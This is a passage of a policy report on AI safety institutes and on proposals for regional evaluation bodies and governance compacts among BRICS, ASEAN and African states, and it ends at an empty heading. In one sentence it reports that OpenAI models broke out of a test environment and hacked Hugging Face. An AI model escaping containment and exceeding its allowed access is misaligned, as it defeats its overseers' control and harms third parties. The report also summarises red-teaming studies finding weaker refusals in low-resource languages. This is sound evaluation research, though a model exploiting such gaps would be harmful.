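# Proposals for a Regional AI Safety Institute and a Shared AI Governance Compact among Emerging Economies

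## What AI safety institutes do and which countries have them

An AI safety institute is a public or publicly backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems and advises its government about them, usually without any power to regulate. The United Kingdom created the first in November 2023. About a dozen jurisdictions, most of them rich, now have one. Several groups of emerging economies have taken up the idea of a regional institute, which would do this work for several states, either as one organisation or as a network of national bodies. Designs exist for Africa and for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China. Southeast Asian leaders agreed in October 2025 to establish a network. Related proposals concern a compact, which is a set of commitments on AI that several states would share, legally binding or not.

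### From Bletchley to Seoul

Until late 2023, governments learned about the risks of new AI models largely from the companies that built them. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes company briefings for officials as the norm at the time. The British government had begun to build its own expertise in April 2023, when it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate official work on the most advanced models. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Companies that attended committed to independent testing of their latest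 models, which created a need for organizations that could do it.

The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Singapore, Canada and the European Union also created or designated bodies, and observers called this imitation the "Bletchley effect". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU signed a statement of intent to link such bodies in an international network. No BRICS or African country signed, and Singapore was the only signatory from Southeast Asia. India joined a broader ministerial statement at the same summit. Kenya joined the network later that year. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (CSIS, 2024) lists it among the initial members due to meet in San Francisco in November.

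### What the institutes do

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and find that they share several traits. All three are small government bodies whose core staff are technical experts, and they focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than all of a state's AI policy. They also lack regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues consider this an advantage because it spares the institutes the procedures and political disputes that come with power over an important industry. They argue that government status still gives the institutes some influence, since a company that refuses access to its models may bring stricter rules on itself.

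AI safety institutes mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone might misuse, or carry out sequences of actions on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. It had also tested whether users could get round the safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking. It released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use.

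Araujo and colleagues group the rest of the work under research, standards and cooperation, all of which draw on evaluation. The research is mostly empirical. One British project concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Work on standards turns findings into guidance. In a 2024 draft, the American institute advised developers on how to list likely threats, define thresholds of acceptable risk and protect models from theft. Cooperation includes agreements with companies, universities and other governments. The British and American institutes have tested a model together before its release, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

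The institutes differed in how much of this work they did themselves. By autumn 2024, only Britain's institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, while the American institute had detailed plans. Japan had announced that its institute would use its partners' evaluations and do no research and development of its own. A regional body with few specialists could plausibly start the same way, though its partners would then decide what to test.

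According to Araujo and colleagues, critics of the first wave of institutes object that they specialise too narrowly and may neglect fairness, bias or national competitiveness, that they duplicate existing standards bodies, and that they are too close to industry. Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute without legal powers needs companies to hand over their models, so if it criticises a company too forcefully, it may lose access to its next model. The company, meanwhile, can cite government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found. American testing also depends on agreements with companies, such as those CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

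An institute's leverage in practice probably depends on where the developers are based. Even if its institute has no powers, a government that could legislate against a company at home has more to bargain with than one whose country has only the company's customers.

### Regulators, research centres and advisory panels

Unlike most AI safety institutes, the European AI Office is a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" to run adversarial tests, and it can fine those that do not comply. Most lists of institutes include it because it also evaluates models and represents the EU in the international network. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found evaluation bodies in eleven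 of the twenty, but only the AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

A research centre, such as Mila in Montreal, produces knowledge about AI but has no standing role in advising the state. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the Canadian safety institute sits inside a ministry, where an office handles policy coordination and international engagement, and it works with Mila and two other national AI research institutes on the science.

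Advisory panels give opinions but do not run tests. In its 2025 report on AI in financial services, India's FREE-AI committee recommended independent audits and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave). Schwab and colleagues class these recommendations as a committee proposal, which banks do not have to follow.

These categories are less distinct when a government is short of time or money. Singapore designated an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute. Germany began with staff inside two existing authorities, one for cybersecurity and one for telecoms and other networks. Yet *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the new body's mandate as purely non-regulatory.

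### The list in late 2026

Some AI safety bodies have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (OECD, 2026) attributes the change to a broader mandate covering both safety and security. Canada's institute became the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. The international network of institutes took nearly the same name in December 2025, according to *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (MLex, 2025).

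The American body has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By late 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the current administration's term for AI in general. Its work still includes voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page also covers assessing rival countries' systems, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, and securing US dominance of international standards. Wählisch takes the 2025 change as a sign of how easily a new government can redirect an institute. The mission also matters to other countries, because any state that relied on American test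 results would be relying on an agency with those instructions.

As of 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues list evaluation bodies outside the United States in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK, as well as in the EU. Germany's is among the newest. The country's National Security Council decided to create it on 8 June 2026, and the formal announcement followed on 31 August.

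India is the only large emerging economy on that list. The position of some others is less clear.

| Country | Institute in late 2026? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | National institute without enforcement powers |
| Singapore | Yes | High-income, but a member of the Southeast Asian group |
| Kenya | Disputed | Member of the international network; accounts differ on whether it has an institute |
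| Brazil | Planned at most | Appears in a survey of existing and upcoming institutes; no evaluation body recorded in July 2026 |
| China | Unclear | A network of Chinese organisations existed in 2024, with little government involvement |
| Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | None recorded | Mapping by Schwab and colleagues, July 2026 |

Sources differ on whether Kenya has an AI safety institute. Wählisch includes it among countries that have established comparable institutes, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) identifies it as the only African member of the network. Schwab and colleagues, who examined Kenyan law and policy, list no evaluation body there. They found a bill, still in committee, that would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. It seems most likely that the longer lists include Kenya because it is a network member, so it is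 safer to treat it as a participant whose institute is unconfirmed.

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance at a Delhi law university, surveys existing and upcoming institutes in countries including Brazil, India, Kenya and China. Because the survey covers both kinds, a country's inclusion does not show that its institute is operating.

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, established a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data with enforcement powers in June 2026, but Schwab and colleagues record no body there that evaluates models. Their sample leaves out Russia, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran, and includes only Singapore from Southeast Asia, so it can't support conclusions about the rest of BRICS or Southeast Asia.

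### Treaties and soft law

States that want a joint institute or a common code can write it into a treaty or choose a looser arrangement. A treaty is a written agreement under international law. States usually sign it first and then ratify it through their domestic procedures. Once it is in force, each ratifying state is legally bound to the others to carry it out. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American and none came from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia.

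Soft law consists of declarations, guides and codes that states endorse but are not legally bound to follow, such as the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Governments can adopt these texts quickly, usually without parliamentary approval.

Within a single country, soft law can carry considerable force even though it is not binding. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", partly because the government is also a large customer. Guidance from financial supervisors works in a similar way, since a firm that ignores it will face the same supervisor again. In both cases, the authority issuing the guidance already has power over the companies. A group of states would have no such power of its own unless a treaty created it, so a soft-law compact would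 depend on each member's ministries and regulators for any force it had.

### BRICS, ASEAN and the African Union

BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates have since joined, and other countries take part as partners. The group invited Saudi Arabia in 2023, but sources disagree on whether it is a member. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) counts it as one, while other lists include only the ten countries above. BRICS has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The chair rotates each year, and leaders adopt declarations by consensus, so any member can block a text. The declarations are not binding. To create lasting institutions, members have signed separate treaties, as the original five did in 2014 to create the New Development Bank.

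The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. Unlike BRICS, it has a charter, in force since 2008, which gives it legal personality and makes consultation and consensus the basic rule for decisions. If members cannot reach consensus, the question goes to the leaders' summit. ASEAN cannot legislate for its members as the EU can, but they conclude binding agreements with one another. Ratification can be slow. Members signed a treaty on smoke haze from forest and land fires in 2002, but Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014.

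The African Union has 55 member states. Its Assembly of heads of state and government also seeks consensus, but can decide most matters by a two-thirds majority if that fails. Some of its decisions bind members under the Union's own rules, and its founding treaty provides for sanctions against states that ignore them, but national governments are responsible for carrying them out. The Union generally creates new legal duties through conventions, which each state must ratify. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, adopted in Malabo in 2014, needed fifteen ratifications to take effect and reached that number only in 2023.

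## Why developing economies might want an institute of their own

BRICS, ASEAN and the African Union could each house a joint institute, but their members would need a reason to pay for one. Supporters usually offer several together: AI does different damage in poorer countries, models work less well and less safely in local languages, governments depend on imported systems they cannot inspect, and few of these governments attend the meetings where others share what they know about AI risk. A government could accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and the arguments do not all support the same kind of institute. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Africa.

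### Risks that differ locally

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* sorts the continent's AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, which is harm from AI's spread through society rather than from an attack or a fault. Its examples of malicious use include fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams. OpenAI also banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. The malfunctions include those of Meta's moderation software, which flagged posts incorrectly 77 per cent of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020 and missed hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. The systemic risks include job losses in outsourced digital work. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by the outsourcing industry's count.

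These are collected cases, not measured rates, so they can't show that any of the harms is more common in Africa than elsewhere. Rich countries have deepfake fraud and bad moderation too. The better-supported claim is that African countries are more exposed, because many have data protection laws that they struggle to enforce.

Testing also cannot address every risk. An evaluation team could check a moderation system before a ministry relied on it, but it could do little about the call-centre jobs or electronic waste that the same mapping covers. Some advocates want a broad remit anyway. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports a September 2025 webinar at which one of its researchers, Scott Timcke, said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some" and called for attention to labour markets and data dependence. The American institute had around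 a dozen staff in 2024, and its remit was much narrower.

State surveillance is harder for an institute to challenge. Ugandan police say facial-recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists worry about how else the police will use the cameras. A national institute that answers to the same government would be badly placed to object. A regional institute might be better placed, but only if its members let it examine their own systems.

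Local knowledge matters in testing. A 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse found that an OpenAI model, working in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Few testers in London or Washington would be likely to think of those products, and even fewer could read the answers.

### Weaker models and safeguards in local languages

Hausa is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for training and testing AI models. The shortage is severe across Africa. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages made up less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large public collection of non-English web text, against 13 per cent for Russian alone. On seven tasks, such as reading comprehension and mathematics, the best model it tested, GPT-4.1, averaged 67.0 across 14 African languages and 81.0 in English.

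GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the gap in general ability between languages has narrowed among the most capable models. *The Token Tax* (2025) found lower accuracy in 16 African languages than in English or French, but the difference was smaller for models that reason step by step before answering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 averaged 93.2 per cent on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 92.9 per cent on a test centred on ten Indian languages. However, a model can average well over 42 languages and still do poorly in one of them, and neither test measures safeguards.

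Most users don't have the strongest model either. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models and found that they were half as accurate in African languages as in English on one knowledge test. Their confidence was also a worse guide to whether they were right. On a scale from 0.5, where confidence carries no information, to 1, where it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, the models scored 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap between these scores almost vanished when the comparison used only English questions hard enough to lower accuracy to the level in the African languages. Much of the problem may be that the same questions are harder for models in these languages, although other ways of matching the questions left most of the gap in place.

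Whether safeguards carry over from English to other languages matters more to a safety institute. *LSR* (2026), a test that puts matched harmful requests to models in English and four West African languages, found that refusals fell from about 90 per cent in English to between 35 and 55 per cent in the other languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, refused none of the Yoruba requests, although they had refused many in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well in both, so a model can understand a language and also behave safely in it.

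Refusal rates can mislead in the other direction as well. *AfriGuard* (2026), by Azime, Alabi and colleagues, covers ten African languages and English, with about 1,000 test prompts per language. An AI model wrote scenarios set in particular countries, and native speakers checked them and labelled each prompt safe or unsafe. Another model then graded the responses of ten models for safety, cultural understanding and quality of language. The safety scores, out of 100, varied enormously between models:

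| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (closed) | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B (open-weight, adapted for African languages) | 55.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 |

Azime and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were garbled or irrelevant. These failures would count as safe behaviour in a simple tally of unanswered requests, but the apparent safety could disappear as the models' command of the language improved. The scores also need some caution because the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the same developer as the top-scoring model, and the researchers checked only a sample of its judgements by hand.

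The pattern extends beyond Africa. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 and found a persistent safety gap. Work on 12 Indian languages found weaker safeguards in languages with fewer resources. A safety filter trained on harmful requests from Southeast Asia, some written locally and some translated, improved on the defence success rate of Meta's Llama Guard by 48 per cent.

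Together these studies strongly support testing in local languages, but they give less reason to expect every model to fail there. In *AfriGuard*, the gap was only two points for the best model and 44 for the worst. Small open-weight models are cheap to run, so schools and start-ups in poorer countries probably use them more than the averages for leading models would suggest. If so, the largest gaps would affect the users with the least money.

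### Dependence on imported systems

Most developing economies buy AI from abroad or build on foreign models, and much of their equipment is foreign too. Huawei has planned to invest $430 million in African data centres, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that such dependence reinforces itself, because companies with money and talent set the standards that other countries must follow. They also note that imported systems often reflect Western data and suit local conditions poorly.

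Using an AI model can cost more in some languages than in others, because providers usually charge by the token, the fragment of text that models read. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured how many tokens the same text needs in different languages. Amharic needed between 2.5 and 9.7 times as many as English, depending on the model, and Swahili between 1.3 and 2.0 times. Llama 3.1 was near the top of the range for Amharic, but its successor, Llama 4, needed only about three times as many tokens as for English. An institute could give ministries this information, which could save them a great deal of money when they choose a supplier.

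An institute would make a country a better-informed customer for AI, but the country would still depend on outside suppliers. Reducing that dependence takes sovereign AI capacity, meaning a state's own computing power, data, skills and models, which costs far more than a testing team.

Model tests also would not catch every danger that comes with foreign technology. In 2020, news reports alleged that cameras at the African Union's headquarters had been used for Chinese espionage, which the Chinese government denied. Cybersecurity specialists would have to establish whether the allegation was true.

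### Absence from the forums where states share risk information

Okolo and Raji trace which countries of the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania, have taken part in international agreements on AI. None of the sixteen countries that had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty by July 2025 was from this group. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico support the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as members, while Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to them as non-members. Participation is broader at UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, which has 194 members and adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

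Developing countries therefore take part in the universal bodies that draw up principles, but are mostly missing from the smaller groups where technical staff compare methods and results, such as the network of institutes formed after the Seoul summit. A government outside those groups may not learn of a problem until someone publishes it.

A country does not strictly need an institute to join the network, though. Kenya, whose institute is unconfirmed, sent its special envoy for technology to the launch. A diplomat can attend, but the country still needs someone who can read, judge and share test results.

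Few African states have people assigned to AI safety. The Global Index on Responsible AI, a 2024 survey, assessed 41 African countries and found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 11 of them. Only Kenya had all three kinds of evidence the index covers: government frameworks, government actions and initiatives outside government. These figures may overstate how much work is under way. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Kenya's evidence included a passage in its digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would cover safety. But the index counts published evidence, so it will miss work that officials never announced.

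### Can countries that build no frontier models affect global risk?

The arguments so far concern harm inside developing countries. There is also a claim that these countries could affect everyone else's risk. Most research on preventing an AI catastrophe concentrates on the United States, China and Europe, on the assumption that countries without leading developers are bystanders. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, dispute this. The systems that worry them would outperform the best humans at high-level tasks and pursue goals that conflict with human values. They give four routes by which countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether anyone builds such a system, and how safely:

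- They could host the supercomputers or cloud data centres that developers use for training. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme.
- Developers improve models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Countries where many raters work could set rules for that labour.
- If companies keep releasing powerful models openly, people anywhere can modify them, so a country's domestic rules on modification start to matter.
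- Developing countries have shaped international rules before. On patents, they pressed the view that public health should come before intellectual property.

The first three depend on conditions, some of which now look more likely to be met than others. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, so few developing states are likely to train one with public money. A foreign company could still put the data centre for such a model on their territory, where their law applies.

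People in developing countries already adapt open models. *AfriGuard* included several adapted for African languages, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe evidence that teaching a model a new language can weaken its safeguards even when the training material is harmless. This is a good reason to test adapted models before release, though it concerns everyday harm much more than catastrophe.

The bystander objection still holds for most individual states. No frontier developer needs the consent of a small country that has no large data centres and few customers. Abungu and colleagues make their claim only for particular countries and coalitions. A state could also use most of these routes through a regulator or its diplomats, without an evaluation team. An institute could add people who know enough to tell the diplomats what to ask for.

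### Sharing the cost

Testing has a large fixed cost. A team needs specialists, computing time and agreements with developers whether its results serve one country or ten. Araujo and colleagues collected the funding that governments had announced by October 2024:

| Body | Announced funding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million | Until 2030 |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | 2024/25 |
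| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | $37 million | Set-up, 2022 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Not given |

These figures are two years old, and they are not directly comparable because the EU figure covers a regulator as well as testing. The British figure averages roughly £15 million a year, so $10 million a year is a reasonable guess at the cost of a small institute.

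Suppose, as an illustration, that a basic team costs $10 million a year and each member after the first adds $500,000 for meetings, legal work and settling different priorities. If *n* states split the bill equally, each pays (10 + 0.5 × (*n* − 1)) ÷ *n* million dollars. The next table shows each state's share with one, five and ten members. It also shows the shares under two less favourable assumptions, one in which each added member costs $2 million and another in which every pair of members has to reach an understanding, at $200,000 a pair. All the coordination costs are invented.

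| Member states | $0.5m per added member | $2m per added member | $0.2m per pair of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m each | $10.0m each | $10.0m each |
| 5 | $2.4m each | $3.6m each | $2.4m each |
| 10 | $1.45m each | $2.8m each | $1.9m each |

Most of the saving comes from the first few members. In the first column, going from one state to five saves each state $7.6 million, and going from five to ten saves each less than $1 million more. If costs rise with the number of pairs of members, each state's share is lowest at ten members, then rises to $2.4 million at twenty and about $5.6 million at fifty-five, the size of the African Union. That is still cheaper than each state running its own institute, but it suggests that a handful of committed states could start a joint institute more efficiently than a whole continent could.

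The sum leaves out the work that grows with the number of languages. *AfriGuard* needed three native speakers to label the prompts in each language, and pooling reduces that work only where members share a language, as Kenya and Tanzania share Swahili. The sum also holds only if every state pays. Non-members can read whatever the institute publishes without paying, so each government has a reason to wait for its neighbours to pay first.

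A shortage of skilled people may be a bigger constraint than a shortage of money. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top AI researchers move abroad, and they expect smaller Latin American countries to gain most from sharing expertise. If ten governments each tried to hire a dozen specialists, they would largely be competing for the same people.

### Objections

Many governments have more urgent needs, and a health minister might reasonably question spending money on testing chatbots. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries and 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide. In low- and middle-income countries, an estimated 70 per cent of children cannot read a simple text by the age of ten.

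Part of the reply is that AI affects people who never go online. A lender can use it to score their loan application, and a fraudster can use it to clone a relative's voice for a phone call. Governments are also putting AI into clinics and schools, and should include checks on these systems in that spending. These points justify a modest contribution to a shared body much better than they justify a national institute at $10 million a year. They don't fully answer the objection where skilled staff are scarce, because a specialist who is testing models can't also maintain a hospital's records system.

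Another objection, that developing economies could simply use the results of tests rich countries already run on the leading models, is right for some dangers but not for language. If a British test shows that a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the finding matters just as much in Accra, and repeating the test there would waste money. But *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* warns that safety scores from English tests may overstate how safe a model is for Yoruba speakers, and that automated graders cannot yet replace native speakers in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. Developing economies could sensibly borrow the results on dangerous capabilities and spend their own money on testing languages and local uses.

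Even the local work can build on what already exists. *LSR* runs on Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. *AfriGuard* presents a safety filter that is small enough for modest equipment and competed with models up to 30 times its size.

Researchers produced these studies without an institute, so governments could fund more such research instead of creating a new organisation. But academics have no duty to repeat a test when a new model comes out, and they rarely see models before release. Their funding can also raise concerns about independence. *AfriGuard* had support from Google.org, the charitable arm of a company whose models it tested. A publicly funded institute would be less exposed to that problem, though it would still need the companies' cooperation.

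The last worry is that "safety" will slow AI adoption in the countries that most need the benefits. Developing countries have argued that a low-carbon transition would hold back growth. Abungu and colleagues consider whether they might similarly resist international safety rules if they came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. An institute without regulatory powers cannot block a product, and a good test result may persuade a cautious hospital to buy one. Still, a critical report could delay a purchase, and there is little evidence on which effect is larger.

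An institute's work probably matters more than its name. Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a "second wave" of institutes, with more attention to innovation and benefits, might appeal to developing countries, and they pointed to India, where the discussion centred on health, education and agriculture. An institute that tested crop advice or clinic software in its users' languages would clearly be useful at home, and a finance ministry would find it harder to cut than one that only repeated British tests.

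## The proposal for a BRICS body to evaluate AI

On 13 September 2026, at the eighteenth BRICS summit in New Delhi, South African president Cyril Ramaphosa asked the group to create "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation" of AI. South Africa had no body of its own for evaluating AI models at the time. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the South African government's news agency, lists four elements he wanted alongside the mechanism: principles of meaningful human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that get stronger as capability increases, and investment in sovereign AI capacity for developing economies. As of December 2026, this is one member's proposal, and there is no public sign that BRICS has decided to act on it.

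Ramaphosa based his case on developers' own warnings, telling the other leaders to listen to companies that fear their systems could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, act on their own, or become hard to control. The Express Tribune's *South Africa's president calls for independent AI oversight mechanism under BRICS* (2026) quotes him agreeing with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, that AI companies should face "formal external checks", audits and government authority. Recent events made his argument easier to make. Mzekandaba (2026) notes in *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach* that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) presents the speech alongside public calls by several AI executives for slower development.

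He compared AI with aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance, where outside oversight is routine. The comparison supports a stronger body than the one he proposed. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft and a medicines agency can refuse to approve a drug, but a scientific evaluation body would only report its findings, and others would have to act on them.

"Mechanism" is also a vague word. Mzekandaba's article presents the idea as an international panel, while SAnews put "global oversight" in its headline. Ramaphosa's sentence could describe a panel of scientists, a laboratory or a network of national bodies, which would differ greatly in cost and in what they could find out. A panel could review published research a few times a year with a small secretariat. A laboratory would need engineers, computing time and access to models. A network could leave the testing to national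 bodies and compare their results.

### What the four elements would require

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners use it to mean that a person who understands the situation decides on an attack and can call it off. The idea needs some adapting for civilian AI. Suppose a welfare ministry uses a model to screen benefit claims, and an official approves several hundred of its rejections an hour. The official is involved in every decision but controls almost none of them. A usable principle would have to specify which decisions a person must make, what information and time that person gets, and who is accountable for mistakes. An AI agent that works by itself on a computer network needs different rules, such as limits on the accounts it can use and a reliable way to stop it. An evaluation body could test whether agents stop reliably by ordering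 them to halt in the middle of a task.

Members could probably agree on such principles fairly easily, since signing them requires no further action, but the principles would change little until national regulators wrote them into purchasing or licensing rules. Reports of the speech don't indicate whether Ramaphosa meant to include military systems, where agreement would be much harder.

Mandatory incident reporting would require more from governments. They would have to define a serious incident, decide who must report it and how quickly, name an office to receive the reports and penalise companies that don't report. BRICS declarations are not legally binding, so each member would need to pass its own law, or all of them would need to agree a treaty.

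Even then, the duty might not reach the companies that matter most. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so a BRICS rule would have covered their incident only if members had made reporting a condition of doing business in their markets. The group's size gives it some leverage to do that. *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (SAnews, 2026) cites figures from India's BRICS presidency that members account for 49.5 per cent of the world's population and 40 per cent of its economic output. But a company could ignore the condition if South Africa imposed it alone. Members might also withhold information from one another. The details of a near miss at a Chinese laboratory might reveal a good deal about Chinese capabilities, and officials in Beijing could be reluctant to send them to a body where Indian officials would read them.

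Tying safeguards to capability requires someone to measure capability and decide which levels call for stronger safeguards. Several leading developers already have policies that do this. A company might promise, for example, that if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would strengthen protections against theft and misuse before releasing it. The EU's AI Act uses a cruder threshold, presuming that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is easy to check, but it misses small models that are unusually good at something dangerous. Thresholds based on capability tests are better targeted. An evaluation body would be most useful for running these tests, because a company that sets and marks its own test has an interest in the result.

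This scheme covers only some of the risks on Ramaphosa's list. Testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but they can't detect mass surveillance or job losses from a capability score, because those depend mainly on what governments and employers do with systems that may be ordinary.

This part of the proposal would probably affect China most. Its developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and users can remove a model's safeguards once they have downloaded it. A serious commitment would therefore have to specify when developers would stop publishing weights. Other BRICS members, which rely on those free models, might not welcome that either.

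Ramaphosa asked for investment in sovereign AI capacity to be "simultaneous" with the other three elements. In effect, he was offering a bargain in which developing economies would accept rules on powerful AI if they also got the means to build and run their own. This investment is the most popular of the four elements and by far the most expensive. He also supported a "balanced and gradual expansion" of the New Development Bank, though SAnews does not report that he connected the two. The bank could plausibly lend for a data centre, since its revenue can repay the loan. Governments would need to fund a testing team through yearly grants because it has no revenue.

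Combining investment and evaluation in one body would create a conflict of interest. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, largely because critics objected that the same agency promoted and regulated nuclear power. If a BRICS body both funded and tested a model, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the results. Separate budgets and managers for the two functions would help.

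### Host, money, access and powers

None of the reports of the speech names a host for the mechanism. BRICS has no permanent secretariat, so a member state would have to host the body, or it would have to operate as a network. Ramaphosa himself praised one precedent, the BRICS Vaccine Research and Development Centre. Leaders welcomed the proposal for that centre in 2018, and members launched it in March 2022 as a set of cooperating national centres. A similar network of AI institutes would avoid an argument over location, but India is the only member that clearly has an institute to contribute. The others would have to create one or nominate a university.

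The members could split the cost of a modest testing team, which makes money less of an obstacle, but they would first have to settle whether Saudi Arabia is a member. SAnews includes it among eleven members, but the parliaments' joint statement of October lists ten countries without it, according to Prokerala's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI for Global South* (2026). It is also unclear whether the ten partner countries, which include Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Nigeria and Uganda, could take part. Ramaphosa wanted deeper cooperation with partners in science and technology, but he is not reported to have offered them a place in the mechanism.

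Access to models would be the hardest part. Evaluators can download open-weight Chinese models, but they need the developer's agreement to examine closed American ones before release or with the safeguards removed. Developers might hesitate to agree if the body includes China, Russia and Iran. OpenAI and Anthropic have left all three countries off their lists of supported locations, so an evaluator in Shanghai or Moscow could have difficulty buying even ordinary access under the companies' terms. An evaluator in Johannesburg, Bengaluru or São Paulo would not have that problem, so the choice of host could determine which models the body can test.

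Without an arrangement for access to American models, the mechanism would examine them only from the outside, while examining Chinese models in depth. China could reasonably object, and users in other member countries would learn less about American models, which include some of the products they use most.

Earlier texts suggest that the body would have weak powers. In their 2025 statement on AI, BRICS leaders wrote that global governance must operate under national regulatory frameworks and respect sovereignty. A body built on those terms could advise but not order a model off the market. Its most important power would then be to publish its findings. If members had to approve each report by consensus, a country whose company had done badly could block it. A founding text could avoid this by giving the scientists authority over their own findings, with governments approving only the budget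 and the yearly programme. This rule would help make the evaluation "independent", as Ramaphosa described it.

### What leaders agreed in New Delhi

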